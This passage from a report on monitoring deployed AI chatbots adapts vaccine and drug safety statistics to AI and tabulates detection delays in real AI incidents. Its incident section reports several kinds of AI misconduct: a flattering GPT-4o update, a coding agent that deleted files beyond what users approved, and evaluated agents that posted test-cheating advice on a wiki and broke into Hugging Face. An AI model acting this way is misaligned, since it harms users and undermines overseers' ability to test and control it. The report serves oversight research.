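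The IC and the empirical Bayes method have another limitation when one version supplies a large share of the reports. They calculate the expected count from the whole database, including that version's reports, so the ratio of observed to expected reports can't exceed the total number of reports divided by the version's own. If the current version supplies half of all reports, the ratio is at most 2, however dangerous the version is, and its EB05 can't exceed 2 either. This seldom matters for drugs, because each one supplies only a small fraction of a national database. *Endocrine toxicity of immune checkpoint inhibitors* used either the IC or the ROR to compare drugs with the full database, but only the ROR to compare them with each other. A chatbot provider should likewise use the ROR to compare versions, or calculate the expected count from its other versions alone.

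The comparison also needs a time window. In *Systematic investigation of time windows for adverse event data mining*, Hochberg, Hauben and colleagues (2009) compared analysis of all reports to date with analysis of sliding windows of one to four years for 27 recently approved drugs. For a chatbot, even a one-year window could include several versions, so the provider should divide reports first by version and then by date.

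An unannounced update leaves no new version name to put in the table. The provider can instead look for a sudden rise in reports over the product's own history, a method called change-point detection. Farquhar compared it with the PRR on 14 harms that appeared late in a drug's life. Change-point detection flagged nine of them earlier than the PRR and one later, with a median lead of 3.5 quarters. The PRR did better for new drugs, which had little history. A provider could use the PRR for each named release and change-point detection between releases.

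Rival models are a useful comparator for harms that appear in all of one provider's versions. But a provider seldom has access to the complaints its rivals receive, so an agency or industry body would have to pool them. When Farquhar added US reports to the Australian ones, signals came a median of two years earlier than with Australian data alone, but no earlier than with US data alone. Large providers would therefore detect harms little sooner by sharing their data, though they could compare their models with those of rivals.

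Changing the comparator doesn't help if every product in the database has the same problem. If dangerous advice about medicines makes up 3% of reports for every version, one version might have 12 such reports out of 400 and the others 240 out of 8,000, which gives a PRR of 1.0. More reports won't change the ratio. Drug databases cover thousands of chemically different products, so few harms are common to all of them. Successive versions of a chatbot often share training data, methods and safeguards, which makes shared harms much more likely. Rival models may have the same harms, since their developers train on similar text.

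Drug reviewers act on reports of some severe harms without waiting for a ratio. CIOMS describes lists of rare, serious events that are often caused by drugs, such as liver failure and toxic epidermal necrolysis, for which one to three reports may be enough for a potential signal. A chatbot provider could make a similar list and include any death after advice to stop a prescribed medicine. More common harms that all versions share need tests that compare the number of harms with exposure.

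## Testing harm rates as use accumulates

A provider that knows how much people have used a version can calculate how many harms to expect and compare that with the number it finds. If the normal rate is one harm per million user-weeks, a version with 2 million user-weeks should have about two, and eight would be worrying. Complaints about other subjects don't affect this comparison, so they can't mask a harm as they can with disproportionality.

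The normal rate, or baseline, can come from an earlier version, from similar people who don't use the product, or from a limit the provider has decided not to exceed. Either of the last two will reveal a harm that every version shares.

### Why repeated ordinary tests raise false alarms

An ordinary significance test with a 5% threshold has a 5% chance of raising a false alarm when nothing is wrong, if the analyst runs it only once. A monitoring team wants to test every week, and each test adds another chance of a false alarm. In 1974 the statistician Klim McPherson showed that testing accumulating data ten times raises the chance to nearly 20%, as Gluud and Thorlund (2025) recount in *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis*. Ten tests on unrelated sets of data would raise it to 40% (1 − 0.95¹⁰), but the increase is smaller here because each test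 reuses the earlier data, so the results tend to agree. A provider that tested for 50 harms this way every week for ten weeks would expect nearly ten false alarms, compared with two or three if it tested for each harm once.

McPherson's remedy was a stricter threshold for each test. With ten tests, a threshold of 1.07% brings the overall chance of a false alarm back to 5%. But the team has to decide in advance how many tests it will run, which is hard when nobody knows how long a version will stay in use. Vaccine safety monitors in the United States use a more flexible sequential test, which analysts can repeat as data arrive without raising the overall false-alarm rate.

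### The maximised sequential probability ratio test

Abraham Wald developed the original sequential probability ratio test in 1945. It tests whether the data better fit a normal harm rate or some multiple of it that the analyst chooses beforehand. Davis (2013), in *Vaccine Safety Surveillance Systems*, describes how this choice confused a team monitoring a new childhood vaccine. The team tested for a 20% increase in risk and for a doubling, and got opposite answers from the same data.

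For example, suppose the normal rate would produce 20 cases, and 24 occur. That result is more probable if the rate is 20% above normal than if it is normal. But it is much less probable at double the normal rate than at the normal rate, so in a test for a doubling, the 24 cases would count as evidence that the vaccine is safe.

Martin Kulldorff, a biostatistician on the project, removed the need to choose. The maximised sequential probability ratio test (MaxSPRT) uses whichever multiple fits the data best. If analysts expect μ cases and observe c, that multiple is c/μ. Kulldorff and Silva (2015), in *Continuous Post-Market Sequential Safety Surveillance with Minimum Events to Signal*, derive the test from the Poisson distribution, the usual model for counts of rare events. Under that model, c cases are more probable at r times the normal rate than at the normal rate by a factor of

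e^((1 − r)μ) × r^c

Setting r to c/μ and taking the logarithm gives the log likelihood ratio:

LLR = (μ − c) + c ln(c/μ)

If c is no greater than μ, the LLR is set at zero, because the test looks only for increases. For eight cases where two were expected,

LLR = (2 − 8) + 8 ln(8/2) = −6 + 11.1 = 5.1

Eight cases are therefore about 160 times (e^5.1) as probable if the rate has quadrupled as they are if it is normal.

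The test gives a signal when the LLR reaches a critical value fixed before monitoring starts. That value depends on the false-alarm rate the team will accept and on how long it plans to monitor, measured in expected cases. For a 5% false-alarm rate and monitoring that ends at 20 expected cases, Kulldorff and Silva give a critical value of 3.63. Eight cases easily exceed it. Seven would just exceed it, with an LLR of 3.8, but six would fall short, with an LLR of 2.6. Planning to monitor for longer raises the critical value only slowly, to 3.95 for 100 expected cases and 4.32 for 1,000.

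A single case can cause a signal if it comes so early that analysts expected fewer than about 0.01 cases by then. Few teams would want to act on one case. Kulldorff and Silva suggest requiring a minimum of three to six cases, which rules out false alarms from one or two, so the critical value can be lower. With a minimum of three, it falls to 3.29, and the test finds a doubled rate slightly more often and slightly sooner. Monitoring still has to begin with the first users, since three of them might be harmed at once.

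### How much use the test needs

Kulldorff and Silva also calculated how often the test detects a real increase and how many expected cases accumulate before it does. The table uses their results for monitoring that ends at 20 expected cases, with no minimum number of cases required. The last column applies them to a version with a million weekly users and a normal rate of one harm in a million user-weeks, so one expected case accumulates each week.

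| True rate | Chance of a signal | Average expected cases at signal | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times normal | 45% | 8.7 | 9 weeks |
| 2 times normal | 92% | 7.0 | 7 weeks |
| 3 times normal | Nearly 100% | 2.7 | 19 days |
| 4 times normal | Nearly 100% | 1.4 | 10 days |
| 10 times normal | Nearly 100% | 0.28 | 2 days |

With 100 million weekly users, detecting a doubled harm rate would take about 12 hours on average. These waits assume the provider finds every case. If it relies on complaints and users report 6% of harms, expected cases accumulate at 6% of the speed, and a seven-week wait becomes more than two years.

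A version with few users may never reach 20 expected cases, because its use declines. If monitoring ends at 10 expected cases, the test detects a doubled rate 69% of the time and a tripled rate 99% of the time. If it ends at 5, those chances fall to 45% and 88%. For small products, the test is therefore mainly useful for detecting large increases in risk, and a provider shouldn't treat the lack of a signal as evidence that the rate of a harm hasn't doubled.

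The baseline also has to be right, because MaxSPRT corrects only for repeated testing. If the true normal rate is twice what the analysts assumed, a harmless version appears to double the risk, and the test will give a false signal 92% of the time. Davis's team had a similar problem when it used old records to compare two whooping cough vaccines. The newer vaccine causes fewer seizures, but at first it appeared to cause more, most likely because the health plans had become better at recording seizures.

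*Adjusting for both sequential testing and systematic error in safety surveillance* (2022) combines MaxSPRT with a separate calibration for systematic error. An AI provider could roughly check for such error by running the test on a few harms that an update can't have affected. If the test gives signals for those too, the baseline is probably wrong.

### How US vaccine monitoring uses the test

The Vaccine Safety Datalink, a collaboration between the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and several health plans, links the vaccination and medical records of more than 9 million people. According to Davis, one reason for adding fast monitoring was RotaShield, a rotavirus vaccine that became available in late 1998. By July 1999, spontaneous reports suggested that it was causing intussusception, in which part of the bowel folds into itself. More than 500,000 infants had received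 at least one dose before the vaccine was withdrawn.

Researchers later replayed old records as if they had arrived week by week, and a sequential test found the RotaShield problem fairly easily, though the researchers already knew what to look for. Since 2005 the project has run such tests, called rapid cycle analysis, on new vaccines as they come into use. Each health plan keeps its own patient records and sends in a few counts a week, such as how many people it vaccinated and how many then had a seizure, broken down by age and sex.

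In one early success, the tests showed that children who received a combined vaccine against measles, mumps, rubella and chickenpox had twice as many seizures as children who received the chickenpox vaccine as a separate injection. The CDC changed its advice for the first dose. The tests were also useful when they showed no increase in harm. In 2005, after spontaneous reports of a paralysing nerve disorder in adolescents given the meningitis vaccine Menactra, weekly tests showed no increase in the disorder, and vaccination continued. This was reassuring but not conclusive, because the number vaccinated was still small.

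The system's speed is easiest to judge from the 2010–11 influenza season. In *Signal identification and evaluation for risk of febrile seizures in children*, Tse, Tseng and colleagues (2012) ran weekly tests for febrile seizures, which are brought on by fever, in 206,174 vaccinated children under five. Comparing these children with those vaccinated in earlier seasons gave a signal in mid-November. Comparing the first two days after vaccination with days 14 to 20 in the same children gave a signal in late December. Spontaneous reports passed their own threshold on 23 November, according to CIDRAP News' *Reports detail risk of seizures in kids after flu vaccination* (2012).

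So active surveillance was about a week faster than spontaneous reporting with one comparison and about a month slower with the other. The slower comparison probably took longer in part because each child's data were incomplete until three weeks after the injection. It is also more trustworthy, because each child serves as their own baseline and a change in how doctors record seizures affects it much less.

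The risk was small, peaking at about 45 extra seizures per 100,000 doses in 16-month-olds who received a pneumococcal vaccine at the same visit. A later FDA study found no statistically significant link between that season's influenza vaccine and febrile seizures, which shows that signals found quickly are not always confirmed.

*Real-Time Pharmacovigilance*, a review by Pfizer staff (Gandhi, Iannacone and colleagues, 2025), gives another example. Early in its use, the shingles vaccine Shingrix appeared to raise the risk of the same nerve disorder fivefold, but the increase did not last. Of the 18 studies in the review, 15 ran their tests weekly or monthly, but even frequent tests can rely on old data. Some studies in the Vaccine Safety Datalink waited 12 weeks for medical records to be nearly complete before analysing them, which is twice the six-week half-life that Vercel reported for AI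 models.

Gandhi and colleagues found no use of rapid cycle analysis for medicines other than vaccines. They think vaccines suit it because many people receive them within a short time and the harms usually follow within days or weeks of a known date. Dangerous advice from a chatbot fits that description well, but emotional dependence on a chatbot does not because it has no clear starting date.

### Influenza vaccines, which change every year

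Influenza vaccines are probably the closest medical parallel to AI models. Manufacturers update them for most seasons and have little time to test each new composition. People receive most of the doses within a few months, so if a harm takes a year to detect, nobody is still using that vaccine by then.

The European Medicines Agency tried to fit monitoring into that schedule with its *Interim guidance on enhanced safety surveillance for seasonal influenza vaccines* (2014). It asked each manufacturer to produce safety results within a month of the vaccine's first use in the European Union, before most people had received it. The manufacturer was to pick a region likely to use the vaccine first, follow at least 100 people in each of five age groups for a week or two, and compare their reactions with those from the previous season.

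A sample of 100 people is large enough to detect a change in common reactions but far too small for rare ones. If 10% of children normally develop a fever and a new vaccine raises that to 30%, a sample of 100 will contain about 30 cases instead of 10. But if a vaccine causes febrile convulsions (also called febrile seizures) in 9 of every 1,000 children, a sample of 100 has a 40% chance of containing no cases. Under the guidance, fever therefore served as an early warning, because a marked rise in fever might mean convulsions would follow.

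The European Medicines Agency withdrew the guidance on 6 June 2025. Its *Explanatory note on the withdrawal of the Interim guidance* (2025) concluded, after more than ten years of results, that the scheme had not been worth the effort. Nobody could tell whether reactions had become more frequent, because the number of people who had received the vaccines could not be established. The case reports were worse than those from routine monitoring, and most described expected reactions. The scheme also did not detect changes in time for the next season's manufacturing, a much easier deadline than the original one of a month. The agency now relies on its standard system, which it strengthened during the COVID-19 pandemic.

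The 2014 guidance called reliable, near real-time data on actual use a fundamental requirement for any manufacturer that relied on reports. The scheme seems to have failed largely because manufacturers didn't get such data, so its record is weak evidence of what monitoring can do when exposure is known. AI providers are better placed because they bill for use and can count it by the hour.

### Febrile convulsions in Australia in 2010

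In 2010 Western Australia suspended influenza vaccination for children under five, 45 days after the first doses. Stokes (2010) reconstructed the events for the state's health minister in *Ministerial Review into the Public Health Response into the Adverse Events*.

| Date in 2010 | Event | Days since first use |
|---|---|---|
| 8 March | Clinics give the first doses | 0 |
| 19 March | The state launches its campaign | 11 |
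| 8 April | A nurse emails the health department about children with high fever and vomiting | 31 |
| 12 April | The children's hospital confirms more convulsions than expected | 35 |
| 15 April | The national regulator has received one report of a convulsion | 38 |
| 20 April | Reports of 23 more convulsions reach the regulator | 43 |
| 22 April | The state suspends the programme | 45 |

Most of the reactions began six to eight hours after the injection, so the time they took to appear added almost nothing to the delay. Parents and nurses also noticed them quickly. Much of the delay came from paperwork. Clinics sent paper forms in batches, some to the state and some to the regulator, and the department that received the nurse's email spent two weeks collecting data before it told the state's head of public health.

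Officials also had no count of the doses given, so they couldn't calculate a rate. Stokes puts the eventual rate at 9 convulsions per 1,000 vaccinated children, compared with a normal rate of 1 per 1,000. *Lessons need to be drawn from the assessment and licensing* reports other estimates, ranging from 3 to 10 per 1,000, for the vaccine made by CSL, the only one of three brands that caused the convulsions.

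MaxSPRT could have detected an increase of this size when about 5% of the children had been vaccinated, if someone had counted every dose and every convulsion within a day or so. For a tenfold increase and a minimum of three cases, the test signals, on average, once enough children have been vaccinated to expect 0.33 cases at the normal rate. At a normal rate of 1 in 1,000, that is 330 children. The state eventually counted 58 convulsions, which at 9 per 1,000 implies about 6,400 vaccinated children.

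Reporting later improved in at least some places. In the second week of the 2015 season, nurses who read every incoming report in Victoria noticed a possible increase in allergic reactions, according to *Allergic adverse events following 2015 seasonal influenza vaccine, Victoria, Australia*.

### Pandemrix and narcolepsy

More than 30 million people in Europe received Pandemrix, a vaccine made for the 2009 influenza pandemic, according to *Reassessment of the risk of narcolepsy in children in England*. In some children it caused narcolepsy, a chronic disorder in which people fall asleep during the day and may suddenly lose muscle control. Regulators announced a possible link months after nearly all the doses had been given.

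Finland began vaccinating against H1N1 on 12 October 2009, and almost everyone under 20 who received the Pandemrix vaccine got it between late October and the end of December. A Finnish neurologist suspected a link between the vaccine and narcolepsy in one child in December, and colleagues discussed it in February, according to *Narcolepsy and H1N1 influenza immunology a decade later*. The public learned of the suspected link on 16 August 2010, when the Swedish regulator issued a press release, more than seven months after the vaccination of Finnish children had ended.

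Nohynek, Jokinen and colleagues (2012), in *AS03 Adjuvanted AH1N1 Vaccine Associated with an Abrupt Increase*, then matched national vaccination records with diagnoses for every Finnish child born from 1991 to 2005. The rate of narcolepsy was 12.7 times as high in vaccinated children as in unvaccinated ones, with about one extra case for every 16,000 children vaccinated. The main analysis stopped on the day before the press release to avoid counting cases that doctors found only because of the publicity.

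About 689,000 children in this group received the vaccine, and the normal rate of narcolepsy was 0.79 per 100,000 a year, so analysts would have expected one case roughly every ten weeks. To detect a tenfold increase, MaxSPRT must run on average until 0.28 cases would have been expected, which takes about three weeks. But symptoms began a median of 42 days after vaccination, according to *Increased Incidence and Clinical Picture of Childhood Narcolepsy*. Children whom doctors referred to a specialist before the publicity then waited an average of 122 days for a diagnosis, compared with 42 days for those referred after it.

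A faster statistical test would therefore have helped little unless doctors had also recognised the disorder sooner. Even with instant diagnosis, waiting six weeks for symptoms and three weeks for the test would have taken up the nine weeks in which Finland vaccinated its children. Nobody was running such a test. Finland had increased its monitoring as the European Medicines Agency recommended, but narcolepsy was not on the agency's list of events to watch.

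The late warning still had some use, because a product can be brought back. The United Kingdom used Pandemrix again in the winter of 2010–11, when it ran short of seasonal vaccine.

### Counting harms in conversations

An AI provider that hosts its own model can get both numbers the test needs. It knows how many conversations each version has had, and it can use a classifier, a program that sorts text into categories such as dangerous and safe, to estimate how many were harmful.

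In *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025) cite a review which found that only 9% of AI health tools registered with the FDA had a plan for monitoring after release. They call for replacing occasional manual checks with tests that have known error rates. Their proposals cover programs that predict or diagnose, not chatbots. They note that the correct answers needed to judge a model's output are often late, expensive or missing, a problem that also applies to chatbots.

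A chatbot's harm rate can rise because an update made its answers worse or because more ill people have started using it. A provider can tell these causes apart by calculating the expected number of harms separately for each type of conversation, much as vaccine monitors do for each age group.

The best-known estimates from a provider's own records are in OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025). It gives the share of users and messages showing possible signs of a mental health crisis or of emotional reliance on the chatbot. The last column multiplies the shares of users by the 700 million weekly users ChatGPT had in August 2025.

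| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | Users per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 490,000 |
| Suicidal thoughts or plans | 0.15% | 0.05% | 1,050,000 |
| Strong emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 1,050,000 |

The groups overlap, so the numbers can't be added. They also count people who showed signs of distress or attachment whether or not ChatGPT contributed to it. Monitoring a version for harm requires knowing how often it answered badly in these conversations. OpenAI reported that an update cut the rate of answers falling short of its standards by 65% to 80%, but gave no rate from real use before or after. Outsiders therefore can't calculate an expected number of harms, although OpenAI presumably can.

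Judging the answers is hard even for experts. Clinicians who rated the same responses for OpenAI agreed 71% to 77% of the time. OpenAI also warned that its estimates might change materially as it refined its definitions and methods, and that later figures might not be comparable with earlier ones.

Changing the classifier that detects harm would be a serious problem for a sequential test. As *Robust Alpha Spending for Unstable Data* points out, these tests assume that data used in an earlier test will not change, so a provider that improves its classifier and relabels last month's conversations breaks that assumption. A provider that applies the new classifier only from today will see a jump in recorded harm, as Davis's team did with seizures, and the jump may come entirely from better detection. It is probably safest to run both classifiers on the same conversations for a few weeks, then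 start a new test with a new baseline.

### Why most flags are false

Even a good classifier produces mostly false flags when the harm is rare. Suppose that 1 conversation in 10,000 is harmful. The classifier flags 90% of harmful conversations (its sensitivity) and correctly passes 99% of harmless ones (its specificity). Out of a million conversations:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
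| Harmful | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Harmless | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |
| Total | 10,089 | 989,911 | 1,000,000 |

Only 90 of the 10,089 flags (0.9%) are correct. OpenAI describes the same trade-off in a footnote and compares it to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000.

A provider that watches only the number of flags will miss real changes. If the harm doubles, flags rise from 10,089 to about 10,180, an increase smaller than the random variation expected in a count of that size. If specificity slips from 99% to 98.9%, perhaps because users have started discussing a film about suicide, flags rise by about 1,000 even if the harm hasn't changed, which is 11 times the increase caused by a doubling of the harm.

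People can solve this by reading the flagged conversations and counting only the confirmed harms. If 1 in 10,000 conversations is harmful and 90% of those are flagged, the provider should expect 9 confirmed harms per 100,000 conversations. On average, MaxSPRT detects a doubling of that rate after enough conversations to expect seven confirmed harms at the original rate. That takes about 77,000 conversations, which produce about 790 flags. If 700 million people each had one conversation a week, ChatGPT would reach 77,000 conversations in about a minute. At two minutes per flag, reading them all would take about 26 hours, so a small team could finish in a day.

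As harms get rarer, there are too many flagged conversations to read long before the provider runs short of conversations to test. For a harm in 1 conversation in 10 million, the same test would need about 77 million conversations and produce over 770,000 flags, which would take about 26,000 hours to read. The provider then needs a better filter. In the first example, applying a second classifier with the same accuracy to the flagged conversations would leave 181 flags, of which 81 (45%) would be real harms. This assumes that the two classifiers make unrelated mistakes. In practice, they will often misclassify the same conversations, so the gain will be smaller.

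Classifiers can also miss harms. In *Helping people when they need it most*, OpenAI says its system sometimes failed to block content because the classifier underestimated how severe it was. As with under-reporting, this doesn't distort the comparison between versions if the classifier misses the same share of harms in each. But a new version may cause harm in a style the classifier has never seen, and its harm rate would then appear to fall.

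### What a provider's logs leave out

Conversation logs record what the chatbot told the user but seldom what happened next. Bowen Wan's conversations, for example, could not have revealed her death. Counting dangerous answers therefore gives an early warning, but someone still has to find out how many of them lead to injury. Harms from fraud or insecure code may leave no sign in the logs.

Harm can also be spread over many conversations. A classifier that reads each conversation separately may flag none of them, even as a user becomes more isolated over several months. To detect this, the provider would have to follow the same users over time and compare them with similar people, which is closer to a medical study than to a weekly test.

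Classifiers look only for harms that someone has thought to define, so an AI provider still needs complaints, and people to read them, to learn which other harms to count.

When other people run an open-weight model, its developer has no log of that use and sees neither the harms nor the exposure. Firms that host the model could count both, but each would see only its own share of use.

Some business customers also have agreements under which the provider doesn't keep their conversations. The provider could still test for harms with an arrangement like the one between American health plans, because the test needs only counts. It could run its classifier as each conversation takes place, record the version and the result, and delete the text. Or the customer could run the classifier on its own system and send in weekly totals. In both cases, nobody at the provider could read the flagged conversations,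 so the customer would have to confirm the harms itself.

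## Recorded delays in AI incidents and the deadlines in reporting rules

For a few AI incidents, company statements and outside investigations give enough dates to measure the delay at each stage. The table covers five cases. Claude's case has two rows because two separate faults degraded its answers. "By" means the event happened on or before that date.

| Case | State of the model | Start | First internal knowledge | Public knowledge | Remedy | Next release |
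|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flattering GPT-4o update | Deployed | 24 April 2025 | 27 April 2025 | By 1 May 2025 | 27–29 April 2025 | GPT-5, 7 August 2025 |
| Degraded Claude answers, first fault | Deployed | 5 August 2025 | Unknown, probably by early September | By 9 September 2025 | 4 September 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.5, 29 September 2025 |
| Degraded Claude answers, second fault | Deployed | 26 August 2025 | Unknown, probably by early September | By 9 September 2025 | 5 September 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.5, 29 September 2025 |
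| GPT-5.6 deleting users' files | Deployed | 10 July 2026 (first known case) | By 16 July 2026 | 10 July 2026 | By 20 August 2026 | Astra, 4 September 2026 |
| Agents' posts on a German wiki | Under evaluation | 24 May 2026 | Unknown, probably by 21 June 2026 | 4 September 2026 | Posts stopped 22 June 2026 | Unknown |
| Emotional dependence on ChatGPT | Deployed | Unknown | By 2 May 2025 | By 2 May 2025 | Partial, by October 2025 | GPT-5, 7 August 2025 |

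Five cases are too few for a useful median, and they leave out undetected harms. Four of the five concern OpenAI, so they are weak evidence about other companies.

### Two problems that came to light within days

On Thursday 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing a GPT-4o update that was sycophantic, meaning it tended to flatter users and agree with them. The release finished the next day. Staff watched early use and user feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday they could see that the model was misbehaving, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Late that night they changed the system instructions to limit the damage. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The partial fix therefore came three days after the release began, and the full fix came after five. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according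 to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, so the update may have reached hundreds of millions of people in those five days.

Before the launch, a few expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy, its other test results looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. User approval was a poor guide because people often like flattery. OpenAI had also used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an extra training signal, which it thinks probably made the problem worse. A provider that relied on ratings to detect this kind of harm could mistake a more harmful version for a better one.

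In roughly the year after May 2024, OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness, or about one every ten weeks. At that pace, if a harm took three months to detect, OpenAI would usually have released the next update by then.

OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners on 26 June 2026 and to everyone on 9 July, the day Axios published *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026). The next day, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1671*, the investor Matt Shumer reported that the model had deleted most of the files in his Mac's home directory while working as a coding agent. Ticong's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol Accused of Deleting Files, Production Data* (2026) reports that two other developers had described similar losses by 15 July, one of them from a live database.

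On 16 July OpenAI's Thibault Sottiaux acknowledged a handful of deletions, which had mostly happened when users gave the agent full access to their computers without the available protections (quoted in Willison, 2026). According to Techzine, OpenAI was already changing the model's instructions and steering users towards safer settings. It later made its coding tool check what it is about to delete. The date of that fix is uncertain, but it came no later than 20 August, when Renascence published *OpenAI Fixes Codex Bug That Deleted User Files Without Consent* (2026). That was 42 days after general release, the same length as the six-week half-life that Vercel reported.

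OpenAI had a warning before this release too. Its *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026), the safety report that came with the preview, notes that the model went beyond the user's intent more often than GPT-5.5 did, though still rarely. In an internal case that Ticong describes, a user approved removing three named virtual machines (computers simulated in software). The agent could not find them, so it picked three others without asking and deleted work on them.

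To judge how common the deletions were, OpenAI would have to compare them with the time agents spent with full access. Dividing a handful of cases by all use of GPT-5.6 would give a tiny rate, even if the risk was high for people who chose that setting.

The system card also describes how OpenAI estimated harm rates before release. It took past conversations with GPT-5.5, had GPT-5.6 write a new final answer to each, and used software to count the unsafe ones. OpenAI predicted that unsafe answers about mental health would fall from 0.03% to 0.02% of answers, and that sexual content that broke its rules would rise from 0.05% to 0.07%. When OpenAI used the method to reproduce GPT-5.5's known rates, the median error was a factor of 1.2.

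These predictions could supply the expected number of harms that a sequential test needs. But they covered only ChatGPT conversations, so they couldn't have predicted that a coding agent would delete files. Each simulation also replaced only the last answer, so the simulations couldn't show how months of conversation affect a user.

### A month of degraded answers from Claude

On 5 August 2025 a fault began to lower the quality of some answers from Claude Sonnet 4, and Anthropic fixed it 30 days later, according to the company's *Model output quality* (2025). A separate fault affected some answers from Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 3.5 for 10 days, from 26 August to 5 September. Worse answers are not always harmful, but the provider has to detect them through the same steps as harms.

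The fault affected only a small percentage of requests, and its impact increased on 29 August. Anthropic had not opened an incident in the 24 days before that increase, but opened one within about a week after it, in the first week of September. This timing suggests that the fault was hard to find because it was rare, though Anthropic gives no date for when staff first suspected a problem. Users' detailed reports helped the company find the causes. A single poor answer would have been weak evidence of a fault, because every model sometimes gives one.

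Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 25 days after fixing the first fault. If the fault had stayed as rare as it was in early August, many users might have moved to the new model before anyone found it.

An earlier fault in the serving software, which runs the model on the company's computers, affected Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 for 56.5 hours (Willison, 2025). Such a fault can change a model's answers while its weights, system instructions and safeguards stay the same. A provider's dated record of changes should therefore include changes to the serving software, or analysts may look for the cause in the wrong place.

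### Posts on a German wiki

On 24 May 2026, AI agents from OpenAI made their first successful post on DseWiki, a nearly abandoned German wiki about programming. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* that the agents, which OpenAI was evaluating, used the site to share advice on cheating in their tests. A moderator noticed the posts in June and began deleting them. Visits from OpenAI's network began on 21 June, and the posts stopped the next day, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026).

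The public learned of this only because outside researchers found the posts, in late August according to TechSpot, and published a report on 4 September. *Nobody's monitoring caught OpenAI's German wiki breakout* (Stan, 2026) stresses that the researchers found the posts by searching the open web. OpenAI confirmed the incident on 5 September.

OpenAI has not disclosed when it learned of the posts. The visits are good evidence that someone at the company knew by 21 June. The researchers infer that staff then shut the agents down, but the posts may have stopped because the tests had ended. Reuters reported only that the company had known for weeks, according to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident'* (2026). If OpenAI learned of the posts on 21 June, they had gone on for 28 days by then, and the public found out 75 days later.

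The start date is also provisional. Other accounts give the duration of the activity as six weeks or two months, and Fortune (2026) reported on 9 September that researchers had identified more affected websites.

OpenAI was much quicker to disclose another incident. In July 2026 its agents, also under evaluation, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI learned of the breach a week later, according to an August article in Fortune (2026), and says it disclosed it the next day. It handled the breach as a security incident, whereas it had classed the wiki posts as research, which it normally reports in papers and system cards.

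This difference in classification probably explains part of the delay over the wiki. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* cites a Reuters report that OpenAI's leaders kept the posts quiet while dealing with the breach, which would also help explain the delay. A company spokesperson denied that its legal team had discouraged an investigation.

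Outsiders can rarely check when a company first knew about an incident. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI invited three researchers from two non-profits to investigate. Nolan reports that OpenAI gave them a few days in its offices and limited the review to roughly the week of the breach.

### Emotional dependence on a chatbot

Delays are hard to measure for emotional dependence because it has no clear starting date. Lawsuits provide the date of a death and the date of the filing, which can be much later. Bowen Wan's parents, for example, sued over drug advice 257 days after she died.

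Company statements at least show how long the response took. On 2 May 2025, when GPT-4o had been available for 354 days, OpenAI wrote that it was researching emotional reliance but had not yet added it to its pre-release checks. In October 2025, OpenAI announced the update that it said had reduced poor answers in sensitive conversations.

At least five months therefore passed between when the company recognized the problem and when it released this partial remedy. During that time, on 7 August, OpenAI made GPT-5 the default model. Most people who had formed an attachment to GPT-4o were probably using its successor by the time the update arrived.

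By June 2026, the GPT-5.6 system card included tests that check for emotional reliance by simulating long conversations, in which each reply depends on what the model wrote before. These tests still can't measure how months of use affect a real person.

### What separates fast from slow detection

The file deletions became known fastest because the person harmed could see the damage immediately and knew which product had caused it. Shumer's post about his lost files also drew 4.5 million views, so other users had reason to suspect the model when their own files disappeared. Many other incidents don't get that kind of attention, as the 170-day mean delay for self-driving cars in the AI Incident Database suggests.

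How quickly a fault is detected also depends on how often it occurs, especially when one case proves little. A single deleted home directory is enough to start an investigation, but it may take hundreds of weak answers from Claude to show that something has changed. A provider can find such faults sooner than by waiting for users to notice a pattern if it asks the model the same questions every day and compares the scores.

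OpenAI's staff were already watching closely when the flattering update came out. Faults that start between planned releases, as Claude's did, get less attention. Providers could watch just as closely after every change to the serving software. They would also have to watch what agents with internet access do on other people's websites. The wiki's moderator noticed the posts in June but may not have known whom to tell.

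Flattery and emotional dependence are harder to detect from ordinary product data because both can make users rate a chatbot more highly and use it more. OpenAI caught the flattery in three days partly because the change was large and sudden. Testing every version for flattery with the same questions could also reveal a gradual change.

Detecting a problem early does not guarantee that it will be fixed quickly. OpenAI had warnings before it released the GPT-4o update and again before it released GPT-5.6. Both times it judged that the evidence did not justify a delay, so better monitoring after release would not have prevented the first harms.

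### The deadlines and when each clock starts

Reporting rules set deadlines for telling an authority or the public about an incident. The table compares four sets of legal or official deadlines with OpenAI's voluntary targets.

| Rule | Deadline | Clock starts | Report goes to | Start date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | When the provider becomes aware | EU AI Office and national authorities | August 2025 |
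| EU AI Act, Article 73 | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | When the provider becomes aware | National authorities | In practice, December 2027 for most systems |
| California's SB 53 | 15 days | When the developer discovers the incident | State emergency office | January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | 72 hours | When the developer learns of the incident | State authority | January 2027 |
| OpenAI's framework | 6 or 12 business days | Unclear, probably after an internal review | The public | September 2026 |

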